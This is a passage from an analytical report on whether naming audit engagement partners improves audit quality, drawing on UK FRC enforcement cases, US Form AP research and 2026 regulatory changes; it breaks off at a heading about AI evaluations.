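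*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK companies' accounts before and after the partner's signature became compulsory. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies reported profits that just reached a target. Auditors issued more qualified opinions, which state a reservation about the accounts, and share prices responded more strongly to reported earnings. Audit fees also rose.

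All the quality measures moved in the direction that supporters of the signature rule would have predicted. But the rule applied to financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, so the first signed reports covered years ending in the spring of 2009 or later, during or just after a deep recession. In a recession, companies write down assets, which lowers their accruals. Auditors also have more reason to qualify their opinions, and the extra work makes audits more expensive. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute these effects of the recession to the signature.

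A difference-in-differences comparison with countries that didn't change their rules would remove part of the problem, but only if the recession affected auditors as much in the UK as in those countries.

Blay and colleagues found that audit quality didn't improve when the Netherlands began naming partners, which is another reason for caution. This doesn't refute the UK result, because the Netherlands has far fewer listed companies, so a modest improvement there would be hard to detect. Still, if a signature reliably made partners more careful, the effect should appear in more than one country. The first year of naming in the United States also produced no conclusive evidence of higher fees.

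If the UK improvement was real, it probably came from partners' expectations. Clients in the first year had no history of signatures to consult, so they couldn't yet avoid partners with bad records. Partners may have expected clients to do so later, though they may also have taken more care simply because signing made them feel responsible.

### How the FRC handles a suspect audit

The FRC uses two procedures. The Audit Enforcement Procedure covers breaches of auditing standards and related rules. The older Accountancy Scheme has a higher threshold, called Misconduct. This is conduct that falls significantly short of what the profession can reasonably expect or that is likely to discredit the profession.

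The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2025* (2025) explains that cases start with press coverage, complaints, whistleblowers, other regulators or the FRC's own inspections of audit files. After initial enquiries, a committee that includes some of the FRC's non-executive board members decides whether to open an investigation. The Executive Counsel, who heads the FRC's enforcement team, then obtains the audit file and the audit team's messages, may interview the people involved, and usually asks an independent expert about possible breaches. The firm and the partner can answer the proposed allegations, and can settle for a smaller fine. If they contest the case, an independent tribunal hears it in public. Fines have no upper limit, and a tribunal or settlement can also exclude an accountant from a professional body.

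Few initial enquiries get that far. In the year to March 2026 the FRC closed 41 of them. It took no further action in 28, opened investigations in 7, and sent 6 to a private process called Constructive Engagement, in which the firm agrees to improve its methods. Since April 2023 it has opened 17 investigations under the audit procedure and 31 rounds of Constructive Engagement, according to the FRC's *Audit Enforcement Procedure Consultation Feedback and Decision Statement* (2026). The FRC doesn't publish the individual outcomes of Constructive Engagement, so in roughly two thirds of these 48 matters, clients and investors could see the partner's name on the audit report but couldn't learn from the FRC that the audit had raised concerns.

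### What outsiders learn before the verdict

When the FRC announces an investigation, it normally doesn't name the partner. But it usually gives the company and the year, and the FRC acknowledges that anyone can then look up who signed the audit report.

Large audit firms objected to these announcements when the FRC consulted on its procedures in 2025. Jones (2026), in *The new 2026 FRC audit enforcement procedure*, summarises their argument that being identifiable can do a partner serious professional harm years before anyone has tested the allegations. Jones is a partner at RPC, a law firm that also responded to the consultation. Some investors' representatives disagreed and valued the early information. The FRC kept the announcements, which it says help maintain confidence in auditors and protect people who rely on the accounts.

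The dispute matters because investigations are slow. Cases that ended in a settlement or an undisputed decision in the year to March 2026 had taken 50 months on average, up from 45 the year before, although two unusually large cases inflated the later figure. Without an announcement at the start, clients might not learn of a failure until the investigation ended, and the partner could go on collecting fees for years.

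Some respondents also wanted the FRC to leave partners out of an investigation until evidence of a personal breach emerged. The FRC refused, saying that UK law and auditing standards give partners and firms distinct responsibilities. The large US firms resisted a similar position, that one person can be answerable for a team's work.

The procedure that took effect on 1 July 2026 adds three ways to resolve a case:

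- In the Early Admissions Process, the firm or partner investigates the audit, normally within six months, and admits any breaches. An independent senior partner must vouch for a firm's review.
- The Accelerated Procedure relies on evidence the FRC already holds. The FRC will normally not announce these cases when they begin.
- Published Constructive Engagement requires the firm's consent. The FRC publishes the firm's name and a summary of the problem, but not the name of the auditor or the company, according to CPIA's *Audit enforcement reform*, a commentary on the changes.

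The first two can reduce a fine by up to 25% for cooperation, compared with a previous maximum of about 15%, and a separate settlement discount can reduce it further. The FRC also replaced the official who screened cases with a more senior one and made the public interest an explicit part of the test for taking action.

Faster verdicts should strengthen a partner's reputational bond, but the other changes could weaken it. A partner whose case goes through Published Constructive Engagement stays anonymous while her firm is publicized, so the firm bears the loss of reputation even though she signed the report.

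### Three failures, five partners

The table gives fines before and after discounts. The delay runs from the end of the financial year under audit to the sanction.

| Audit | Firm's fine | Partner's fine | Ban | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BHS, 2014 | PwC: £10m, cut to £6.5m | Steve Denison: £500,000, cut to £325,000 | No audit work for 15 years | Nearly 4 years |
| Carillion, 2014–2016 | KPMG LLP: £26.5m, cut to £18.55m | Peter Meehan: £500,000, cut to £350,000 | 10-year exclusion from his professional body | About 7 to 9 years |
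| Carillion, 2013 | KPMG Audit: £3.5m, cut to £2.45m | Darren Turner: £100,000, cut to £70,000 | None reported | Nearly 10 years |
| BDO, various clients | BDO: £6.5m, cut to £5.85m | John Everingham: £210,000, cut to £189,000 | No audit work for 6 years | About 6 to 11 years |
| BDO, various clients | Same fine | Kevin Cook: £100,000, cut to £90,000 | No audit work for 3 years | About 6 to 10 years |

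BHS was a department store chain whose owner sold it for £1 in 2015. The next year it went into administration, a form of insolvency, with debts of £1.3 billion and a £571 million shortfall in its pension fund. PwC had approved its 2014 accounts on the basis that it would stay in business. Accountancy Age's *PwC fined a record £10m over BHS audit* (2018) reports that Denison admitted misconduct and agreed to the 15-year ban.

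The FRC also held his office partly responsible. It required PwC to monitor its Leeds audit practice and report on it every year for three years, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against PwC and former audit partner in relation to BHS* (2018).

City AM's *PwC faces record-breaking £10m fine over poor BHS audit*, citing Sky News, reported that Denison had left the firm after more than 30 years, the week before the FRC announced the penalties. A 15-year ban from audit is probably permanent for someone at that stage of a career. It may also have harmed him less than it would have a newly promoted partner.

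Carillion, a large construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018, and the FRC opened its investigation that month. In October 2023, the FRC sanctioned KPMG and the two partners who had led the audits, both of whom had left the firm, according to its *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023). Bloomberg Tax's *UK's FRC Fines KPMG, Two Former Partners Over Carillion Audit* (2023) reports that the firm and both partners were fined. PQ Magazine's *FRC hands out record £21m in fines to KPMG* adds that Meehan, one of the two partners, was excluded from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales for 10 years.

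That exclusion probably made little practical difference, because an earlier one already barred Meehan from leading audits. In 2022, before the FRC published its findings on the audits themselves, a tribunal dealt with a separate case about false and misleading information that members of KPMG's team had given to FRC inspectors reviewing the 2016 audit. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the FRC, says the tribunal fined Meehan £250,000 and excluded him for 10 years, and fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* also lists four former employees among those punished.

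Jon Holt, KPMG's UK chief executive, said that "our audit work on Carillion was very bad, over an extended period," according to Bloomberg News' *KPMG U.K. Fined a Record £21 Million Over Carillion Audit Scandal* (2023). Eight months before the fine, the firm had settled a lawsuit seeking £1.3 billion over the audits. That claim was more than 40 times the fine before discount, which shows why a firm may worry more about the courts than about the regulator.

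Some of Carillion's own accountants were also at fault. Five people who had prepared its accounts, including two former finance directors, admitted recklessness in settlements with the FRC in December 2025. Their failings included using forecasts for three construction contracts in the 2016 accounts that were over £200 million more optimistic than those of the teams on site. The two former finance directors also had several chances to show KPMG the true state of the construction contracts, but didn't do enough to make sure its audit team found out. Auditors should test what managers tell them, but some of the blame that falls on the partner who signs an audit report belongs to the people who produced the accounts.

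A senior manager at BDO invented audit evidence and pasted copies of partners' signatures into 39 audit reports without permission between 2012 and 2019. Everingham and Cook were the partners supposedly in charge of most of the affected audits. According to the FRC (2025), Everingham failed to supervise 21 of those audits and Cook 13. Everingham also issued ten other reports without enough evidence, apparently after little or no review.

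BDO's systems made this easy. Partners had no reliable way to check which audits the firm had assigned to them, and when a partner left, others could inherit clients without being told. In May 2019 a partner found an audit report on the public company register with an unauthorised copy of their signature. BDO didn't investigate the manager, who used a partner's signature without permission again before the firm suspended her in December.

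This case shows that publishing a name has limits, because a signature rule relies on the person named having done the work or at least read the report. When a firm doesn't ensure this, readers who trace a bad audit to a name may blame someone who never saw it, though here the partners were also at fault for not looking. BDO had received internal reports that raised, or should have raised, doubts about the manager's honesty, and it responded inadequately, so colleagues' silence wasn't the main problem. Basu and Shekhar's model concerns colleagues who prefer not to report, but reporting also helps only if the firm acts on it.

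Both partners had left BDO when the FRC announced the settlement in November 2025. The notice doesn't say when or why.

### What the fines cost partners

The latest totals are well below the peak of the Carillion year. The amounts below are before discounts, and the averages are simple divisions.

| Year to March | Fines on audit firms | Fines on audit partners | Average partner's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
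| 2024 | 8, totalling £47.2m | 9, totalling £1.02m | £113,000 |
| 2025 | 6, totalling £14.1m | 5, totalling £0.42m | £84,000 |
| 2026 | 6, totalling £16.3m | 7, totalling £0.96m | £137,000 |

The 2026 total, including fines on accountants who work inside companies, is £18.2 million, or £12.9 million after discounts. These totals depend heavily on single cases, so they are weak evidence of whether audits are improving. KPMG's Carillion fines alone made up £30 million of the 2024 figure.

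*Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues), a report from the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield, argues that such fines are far too small to deter anyone. From 2015 to 2022, the regulator's fines for poor audits averaged 0.16% of the Big Four UK firms' revenue and 0.85% of their profits. Partners at these firms earned £872,500 on average in 2022, 31% more than in 2020.

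If a firm shared that cost equally, an average partner would lose about £7,400 a year. Even the Carillion fines, £21 million after discounts, would come to £35,000 per partner in a hypothetical firm of 600, or about 4% of average pay. A partner who spots a colleague's mistake might well decide that avoiding a small chance of exposure and a £35,000 loss isn't worth a quarrel.

Comparing the fines with total revenue understates their size relative to the audit business, because between 75% and 85% of Big Four revenue comes from services other than audit. The fines would be about 0.6% to 1.1% of audit revenue alone, which is still a small share. Brackley and colleagues add that consulting income gives firms a reason to keep audit clients happy.

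Averages also don't show what happens to the partner who led the audit. After discounts, the fines on Denison and Meehan for their audits were 37% and 40% of a Big Four partner's average annual pay. The average partner fine in the year to March 2026 was £114,000 after discounts, or about seven weeks' pay at the same rate. However, only two of the seven partners fined worked for Big Four firms, and the others may have earned much less. The FRC takes an individual's finances into account, so a partner with less money may face a smaller fine for the same mistake.

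A ban can cost a partner far more than a fine. A partner who would otherwise have earned £872,500 a year for ten more years could lose income worth about £6.7 million today, discounted at 5% a year, or 19 times Meehan's £350,000 fine. This is an upper limit because a banned auditor can earn money in other ways. The same partner two years from retirement would lose at most £1.6 million.

Bans are much rarer than fines, however. The FRC's latest review describes bans on audit work for only two of the seven partners it fined, both in the BDO case. After an ordinary failure, a partner will most likely receive a reprimand and a fine worth some weeks' or months' pay.

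The King & King case shows how weak a deterrent a fine can be next to a single client's fees. The firm audited 144 companies linked to the GFG Alliance, a group of steel, energy and finance businesses under common ownership. All the profit from this work went to the partner who had brought it in, £414,202 in one year and £463,265 in the next. The FRC found that these sums threatened his independence. It fined the firm and the partner £408,684 between them before discounts, less than half of what he had earned from the work in two years. He would have earned some of that money even if he had audited more sceptically, so not all of it was a reward for bad work. But if he expected to lose the clients by challenging them, even a fine he was certain to receive would have cost him less than losing two years' profit.

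Brackley and colleagues also examined the last audit reports of the 250 largest listed companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only about a quarter warned that the company might not survive. As with the missed bankruptcies in Taiwan, the sample includes only companies that failed, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, and some collapses are hard to foresee. The stronger evidence is that auditors warned about only 20 of the 39 companies that had reported both a loss and debts larger than their assets. The FRC did not publicly identify most of these audits as failures, so the partners who signed them may have lost nothing. This supports the report's argument better than the average size of fines does.

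In its *AEP Sanctions Policy* (2026), the FRC says it aims for sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and it treats reprimands, bans and orders to improve as a key part of enforcement alongside fines. These other penalties must be common or severe enough to worry most partners if they are to answer the claim that fines alone are too small. Larger changes are unlikely soon. Board Agenda reports that the government called off further audit market reform in 2026, although it still plans to give the FRC a firmer basis in law.

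### Whether clients and employers punish partners too

By the time the FRC announced its sanctions, all five partners in the three main cases had left their firms or were reported to have left. This does not show that their careers were ruined, because many partners would leave during such long delays anyway. If partners typically stay for 20 years, with the same number retiring each year, about a third will leave within seven years for ordinary reasons. Firms may have forced some of the five out, and some may have retired as planned.

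Other partners seem to have kept auditing. The FRC ordered the firm Mazars to train its engagement partner for the retailer Studio Retail in the areas where that audit had gone wrong, which would make little sense if he had given up auditing. In a smaller case about the advertising company M&C Saatchi, the FRC fined KPMG £2.25 million and its partner £75,000 before discounts. The FRC's notice, *Sanctions against KPMG LLP and audit partner* (2024), doesn't describe him as a former partner.

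These records show that partners are formally disciplined, but not whether clients or employers also penalise them, because they don't include the partners' other clients, their pay or the jobs they took next. The firms' complaint about early announcements is better evidence of that, since it implies that they expect clients or colleagues to react when a partner can be identified. But firms under investigation have an interest in making publicity sound harmful, and Jones's summary gives no count of lost clients.

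The UK's slow procedure would allow a good test. Researchers could follow a partner's other clients between the opening announcement and the sanction, before any ban forces them to leave, and compare them with the clients of colleagues in the same office. The main difficulty is that there are few cases. Collecting a convincing sample could take a decade or more, because only 17 audit investigations were opened in about three years and some of those partners were near retirement.

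## United States partners before and after their names became public

Until 2017 a US company knew which partner led its own audit, but it usually couldn't find out which other companies that partner audited. Researchers can study those years to see whether audit firms disciplined partners when clients had little reason to demand it, and then check what changed once the names were public.

### Discipline before 2017

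Aobdia and Petacchi used confidential regulatory data to identify partners in the years before their names were public. They found that a restatement led to partner changes both at the company that restated and at the partner's other clients.

The changes at other clients are the better evidence that firms disciplined partners, because directors there might never have learned that their partner had also led the failed audit. This evidence isn't conclusive. Some clients may have heard about the failure privately, and a firm might move a partner simply because the restatement takes up her time.

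Firms with ineffective quality control over their partners did much less. They kept poor partners, especially those who brought in large fees, and when they did replace a partner, the new one was no better.

Fees would affect whether a firm moves a partner off her audits after a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving her would cost the firm a fifth of her clients' fees, and leaving her in place would add $500,000 to its expected losses from future failures. If her clients pay $1 million, moving her costs $200,000, so the firm gains by moving her. If they pay $5 million, moving her costs $1 million, so the firm is better off keeping her. The firm would then have the least reason to move the partners with the largest clients, although their failures would hurt the most investors. Publishing her record could change this, because clients who learn about the failure may leave even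 if the firm does nothing.

So the large firms' claim that they already disciplined their partners holds only for firms with good quality control. Aobdia and Petacchi conclude that publishing names may be necessary where a firm's own system fails. Aobdia found in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* that such failures are also associated with worse audits at the largest firms. Those audits took more hours and brought in no higher fees, so the problem wasn't a lack of time.

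Firms also inspect a selection of their partners' audits. According to Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, partners and their teams can often predict which audits the firm will choose and concentrate their effort on those. This makes a good rating more likely, and there is some evidence that the clients' accounts improve in the inspection year. But a firm that relies on these ratings judges partners by their best work and may learn little about the audits they didn't expect it to inspect.

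Aobdia found in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* that after PCAOB inspectors reported deficiencies in an audit, the firm put more effort into that audit and into others by the same partner or office. The client whose audit was deficient was also more likely to change auditors. Other clients may not have heard about the deficiencies, though. Whitehouse (2017) reported on research suggesting that firms protected weak partners from clients' scrutiny by saying little about inspection results.

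Honigsberg, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2019), notes that between 2005 and 2016 the PCAOB concluded that auditors should not have issued 14% to 33% of the opinions it inspected. An auditor who gathers too little evidence may still reach the right opinion, and the PCAOB doesn't choose audits purely at random, so these percentages aren't rates of audit failure. Still, the figures suggest that internal discipline left many poor audits uncorrected.

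KPMG obtained confidential information about the PCAOB's planned inspections. When the scandal became public in April 2017, the firm withheld the names of the partners involved. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) explains that investors couldn't tell whether a company had a new audit partner because of routine rotation or because KPMG had dismissed the old one. Form AP was already in use, but it shows only who leads an audit, so a firm can still withhold the reason for a change.

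### How a proposed signature became Form AP

In 2008 a US Treasury advisory committee recommended that engagement partners sign audit reports, according to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*. The PCAOB asked for comments on the idea in 2009. It argued that signing would make partners feel more accountable, much as having to certify their companies' accounts personally does for chief executives. It also thought investors would benefit from knowing who was responsible.

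*What's in a Name?*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the 23 letters the PCAOB received in response. The Council of Institutional Investors supported the signature, and the audit firms opposed it. The firms argued that partners were already accountable. They also feared that a partner named in the audit report would become personally liable as an expert. If a company sells shares using a document that includes an expert's opinion, US law requires the expert's written consent, and investors can sue the expert if the opinion is wrong. PwC warned that worried partners would avoid difficult judgments and do extra work that made audits more expensive without making them better.

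The firms objected that partners were already so accountable that naming them would change nothing, and also that naming them would make them overcautious. Both objections can be right only if partners' concern for reputation was already as strong as it could usefully be and the extra caution would come from fear of lawsuits.

In 2011 the PCAOB dropped the idea of having partners sign and proposed printing the partner's name in the audit report instead. The firms still objected. In 2015 the PCAOB suggested naming the partner on a separate form. It adopted the rule that December, and the SEC approved it in May 2016. The investors' council was disappointed because shareholders read the audit report, while the form might not appear until weeks later. Most firms accepted the form as a way to be more open, since it reduced the risk of lawsuits, but KPMG said the form wouldn't make partners more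 accountable or audits better. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member who had wanted partners to sign, voted for the form as a compromise.

The United Kingdom dealt with the same worry by providing in law that a partner's signature adds no civil liability, while the PCAOB kept the name out of the audit report. US partners therefore never experience whatever effect signing their own names may have, so a disappointing result from Form AP is weak evidence of what a signature would have done.

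### Whether audits improved in the first year

Using a simple comparison, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found in *Audit partner identification and characteristics* that audit quality and fees rose in the first year of Form AP, and that auditors finished their reports sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues began with a similar comparison, using companies whose auditors reported between 31 January and 29 June 2017. They then made difference-in-differences comparisons with three other groups:

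- Large companies that already identified the partner publicly, in recordings or transcripts of their annual meetings. The researchers searched the websites of companies in the S&P 1500 share index and found 167 that did so in 2016.
- Companies whose auditors reported in the seven months before the rule took effect.
- UK companies, whose partners had been signing since 2009.

The table shows how the companies newly covered by the rule changed, first compared with their own previous year and then with each group.

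| Compared with | Discretionary accruals | Predicted risk of misstatement | Probable errors in opinions on internal controls | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same companies a year earlier | Lower | Lower | More | Higher |
| Companies that already identified the partner | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 4% higher |
| Companies that reported just before the rule | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
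| UK companies | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not tested | No clear difference |

The apparent improvement in accruals and misstatement risk disappears in every comparison with another group, so something other than the rule probably caused it.

In all, Cunningham and colleagues tested nine measures of quality against the first two groups, including write-downs, unusual items and profits that just reached analysts' forecasts. Eight showed no significant effect. On the ninth, companies newly covered by the rule became quicker to report bad news relative to good news. That would benefit investors, but accounting researchers disagree about whether the standard test for it works, and one positive result out of nine could also be luck.

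The study did not detect an effect, and its data were good enough to rule out a large one. In the comparison with companies that already identified the partner, the 95% confidence interval for the change in discretionary accruals, measured as a fraction of the company's assets, ran from −0.019 to +0.014. The largest reduction in that range is less than half of Carcello and Li's estimate for the UK signature, which was −0.041.

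Comparisons with two of the groups could still miss a real improvement. A partner with one client reporting in December 2016 and another in February 2017 knew in December that her name would soon be public, and may have taken more care with both. A partner whose name came up in a recording that few people heard may have felt little pressure until Form AP put it in a searchable database. If so, the rule would have improved audits in the comparison groups too. The comparison with UK audits avoids these problems, and its results were no more encouraging, although UK auditors work under different laws and the researchers could test fewer measures.

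The researchers also found lower discretionary accruals after naming among clients with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. If partners care about being named, they should care most about the audits likely to go wrong. But the other quality measures didn't show the same pattern.

Cunningham and colleagues couldn't yet use the most direct measure, a count of the failures among the first audits with named partners, because a restatement comes on average more than two years after the start of the misstated period.

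### More warnings and more false alarms

*U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors issued more going-concern warnings after the rule took effect, and that more of those warnings were false alarms.

This is how a partner worried about her reputation would behave if clients punished missed bankruptcies but forgave false alarms, as Chang and colleagues found they did in Taiwan. It also fits a model by Carcello and Santore (2015), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which identifiable partners collect more evidence and report more cautiously than would be best for everyone.

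A new accounting standard on how managers should disclose doubts about a company's survival took effect at about the same time as Form AP, so Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern warnings out of their own tests. If managers began disclosing these doubts more often, auditors would have issued more warnings even without Form AP.

### How investors used the names

Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, examined whether the share market reacted when firms filed Form AP. Over the first three years, they found little sign of a response in trading volume, the size of price movements or the gap between buying and selling prices, even when the form named a partner associated with a restatement.

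Aobdia and Castellani, working with Paul Richardson, studied share prices in the days around the announcement of a restatement. They followed companies that had restated nothing but shared an audit partner with the company that had. These companies' returns were 0.86 percentage points lower than those of other companies affected by the news, a difference of $8.6 million for a company worth $1 billion.

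The two results are compatible. A company usually has the same partner as last year, so investors learn very little from a new form. Even when the partner has a bad record, investors may already know the name by the time the firm files the form. A restatement is new information, and investors who know the partner's name can then work out which other companies' accounts to doubt. Form AP seems useful mainly as a record to consult when something has gone wrong.

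The fall was larger after more severe restatements, as one would expect if investors were judging the quality of the partner's work. It was also larger for small, unprofitable and risky clients. Clients of both the Big Four and smaller audit firms lost value, so, as in China, a famous brand didn't protect the partner's other clients.

Companies that share an industry or an audit firm with a restating company often lose value too. Aobdia and Castellani say they ruled out these effects as the explanation for their result. Because firms don't assign partners at random, it is harder to rule out that the partner's clients resemble one another in ways that investors notice and researchers don't. Aobdia also advises the PCAOB, whose rule the result supports, although the researchers speak only for themselves.

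An experiment avoids the problem of how partners and clients are matched. Lambert and colleagues (2018), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had restated its financial statements. But participants were told about this connection, while a real investor has to look for it.

In *Tracking "Bad Actor" Audit Engagement Partners* (Frost, 2019), Sandy Peters of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, said that large investors were examining partners' names. She said they could also see where firms sent their most "agreeable and client-friendly" partners. If so, partners could damage their reputations with investors by pleasing clients too much, even if none of their audits had failed. Investors have few ways to act on this except by selling their shares. On average, about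 98% of shareholders' votes that year supported the choice of audit firm.

Company directors were less enthusiastic. Eileen Kamerick, who chaired an audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's audit), told Frost that publishing the names added no meaningful protection for investors because partners already knew their responsibilities. Bob Herz, who chaired another audit committee, said that people in the industry already knew which partners had led audits that the PCAOB found deficient. If he is right, partners had a reputation to lose among their peers long before Form AP, and publishing their names mostly extended that reputation to people outside the industry.

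The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the chairs judged auditors through conversations with managers, surveys and the firm's inspection reports. They also valued keeping the same audit team. The article doesn't mention the published records of individual partners. Directors may still check these records when choosing a new partner, but there is little sign that they use them routinely.

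### Which partner loses business

A restatement often corrects several years of accounts, and the partner who led those audits may have moved on before anyone finds the mistake. In his doctoral dissertation, *Which Engagement Partner Pays the Price for Misstatements?*, Arguello (2025) used this turnover to separate US partners connected with restatements announced between 2017 and 2021. He called partners culpable if they had audited the misstated years and non-culpable if they hadn't.

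| | Culpable partners | Non-culpable partners |
|---|---|---|
| Early removal from the client that restated | Some evidence, lasting at least two years | No such pattern reported |
| Early removal from other clients | No evidence | Yes, two years after the announcement |
| Partner's client list as a whole | Worse | Worse |

For both groups, the damage to the partner's whole client list was concentrated among partners at the six largest firms.

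The culpable partners' losses are narrower than those in Taiwan or China, where failed auditors also lost clients that had nothing to do with the failure. They are also narrower than the losses Aobdia and Petacchi found in the United States before partners were named, even though other clients could now look up the partner's record. The studies cover different years and use different methods, so this doesn't prove that naming made partners safer. But nobody has shown that Form AP added much to the discipline firms already imposed.

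The losses among non-culpable partners are more troubling because they weaken the reputational bond. Being careful doesn't protect a partner from a mistake in accounts that someone else approved. If she loses clients over such a mistake, she has less income to protect and no added reason to be careful.

If clients and firms also blame a partner for her predecessor's mistake, she could even have a reason to hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she takes over a client and finds an error in accounts her predecessor approved. Insisting on a restatement now would cost her 100,000 in future income. If she keeps quiet and the error comes out later, she will have approved wrong accounts herself and will lose 300,000. If she cares only about her income, she does better to keep quiet unless the chance of later discovery is above one in three. If clients and firms blamed only her predecessor,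 insisting on a restatement would cost her nothing, and even a small chance of discovery would be reason enough to insist.

In Basu and Shekhar's toy model, a named successor stays silent because reporting a colleague is unpleasant and brings her no reward. Arguello's result suggests that she may also lose business for reporting. Phillip Austin, an audit executive at BDO, made the related point to Frost that a partner who was "nearby" when a restatement happened may be the one who uncovered the problem.

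There are more innocent explanations. A partner might hand over other clients to make time for cleaning up after a restatement. A firm might also give its most troubled clients to partners who were already losing business. And some of the partners Arguello calls non-culpable may deserve part of the blame, for example for being slow to notice an old error that was still affecting the accounts.

### When partners suffer for good work

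Firms can also discourage candour more directly. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, found that firms were more likely to move partners to other clients if they had reported a serious weakness in a client's internal controls. These partners' new client lists brought in lower fees and included fewer companies that need an audit of their internal controls.

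The damage was greater when the client was economically important and at firms outside the Big Four. Aobdia and Petacchi found that weak firms kept poor partners who brought in large fees. Together, the two results suggest that revenue can influence how a firm disciplines its partners more than audit quality does. Some of these partners may have been slow to find the weakness, and their firms may have been right to move them. But Bakke and Rowe think firms are putting client relations first, and warn that this may help explain why auditors report too few weaknesses.

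### What follows a public sanction

The penalties are much heavier when a regulator publicly punishes an individual. *Consequences for Culpable Auditors* (Krishnan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied auditors named in SEC or PCAOB enforcement actions. Between 38% and 73% left their firms within a year, three to four times the rate among comparable unpunished auditors. Of those who left Big Four firms, 83% also left the profession.

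Most of that last figure appears to reflect ordinary career changes, because 58% of unpunished auditors who left a Big Four firm also quit the profession. The sanction is associated with the remaining 25 percentage points.

*Consequences for Culpable Auditors* (2026), a Temple University Fox School of Business summary of the same research, describes a sample of 465 auditors punished between 2003 and 2019. About 77% of those who left smaller firms stayed in public accounting. A Big Four partner may have more to lose from a sanction because she is less likely to stay in the field.

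Most of the sanctions suspended the auditor from working on public companies, often for several years. Fines were less common and generally smaller than those on firms. Many of the departures must be due to the suspensions as well as any loss of trust.

The researchers also compared the auditors' purchases and sales of property before and after the sanction, and found no significant difference from their unpunished peers. Few of them seem to have needed to sell a home to raise cash. That rules out widespread financial ruin but not a large drop in income, which a wealthy partner could absorb from savings. Discussing an earlier version of the findings in Thomson Reuters' *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions?*, Mihir Mehta, one of the researchers, said that many of these auditors kept their jobs and that those who lost them found others "quite easily".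 Those new jobs may have been outside the profession, and may have paid less.

### How jurors treat a partner's record

Form AP lets a lawyer find out whether the partner behind a failed audit has been involved in a restatement before. Audit firms had feared that naming partners would lead to more liability, and Mowchan and Reckers (2021) tested one way this could happen. In their experiment, summarised in ScienceGate's *auditor liability* collection, jurors considered a lawsuit over a partner's second restatement, at a client unrelated to the first.

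Jurors held the firm more liable if it had put the partner on probation with a co-partner after the first restatement, and also if it had dismissed her after the second. They took these steps as signs that the partner was at fault and that the firm had supervised her badly. Knowing about the earlier restatement didn't by itself make jurors hold the firm more liable.

A firm that disciplines a weak partner may therefore create evidence against itself. The problem is probably worse for probation than for dismissal. US federal courts generally don't let anyone use a step taken after the harm as proof of negligence, so jurors in a real case might never hear about the dismissal. They could hear about probation, because it began before the second audit failed. That is unfortunate, because probation might have prevented the second failure.

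Another experiment, *The effect of audit opinion signature on a jury's perception of negligence*, found that trust explained the connection between how an audit opinion was signed and jurors' views of how negligent the auditor had been, and that firm size made no difference.

### The PCAOB in 2026

Form AP doesn't appear to have changed in 2026. The PCAOB's *Form AP* instructions still require firms to give each engagement partner a 10-digit identification number. The form could eventually include more information. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm Reporting Standards* describes a plan, which needed SEC approval, for firms to report figures in eight areas about themselves and their individual audits. In July 2026 the PCAOB was asking for comments on whether to work on such figures in future, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026).

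The PCAOB, the regulator behind the form, has changed much more. In January the SEC (2026) approved its budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. A week later the SEC announced that it had appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the audit firm EY, and three other new board members. The number of enforcement actions had already fallen in 2025.

The new board was also considering inspections that focus more on firms' quality control, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). If inspectors spend less time on individual audits as a result, they will produce fewer findings that anyone can trace to a partner.

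The board wants to relax its quality-control standard, QC 1000, which is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. According to the PCAOB, the June proposal would let firms destroy the related records after five years instead of seven. Corso (2026) reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that the proposal would also drop a requirement for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems. Aobdia and Petacchi's results suggest that relaxing the standard is risky, because the firms with ineffective systems were the ones that kept poor partners.

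Two changes to settled enforcement cases could affect reputations directly. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that the PCAOB has restricted the naming of audit clients in these cases and dropped its "gag rule". Such rules stop people who settle from publicly denying the accusations, so a punished partner may now find it easier to defend herself. Leaving out the client's name matters most when the PCAOB punishes only the firm, because a reader who doesn't know which company's audit failed can't look up the partner on Form AP.

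The PCAOB can still pursue individuals. On 30 September a federal court in Washington ruled for it in a case arising from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). But with fewer enforcement actions, a partner's bad audits are less likely to come to light. In Lee and Levine's model, whether naming partners improves audits depends critically on outside oversight. Results from the first years of Form AP may therefore be a poor guide to its effects under a smaller and more lenient regulator.

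## Whose name stands on an AI evaluation

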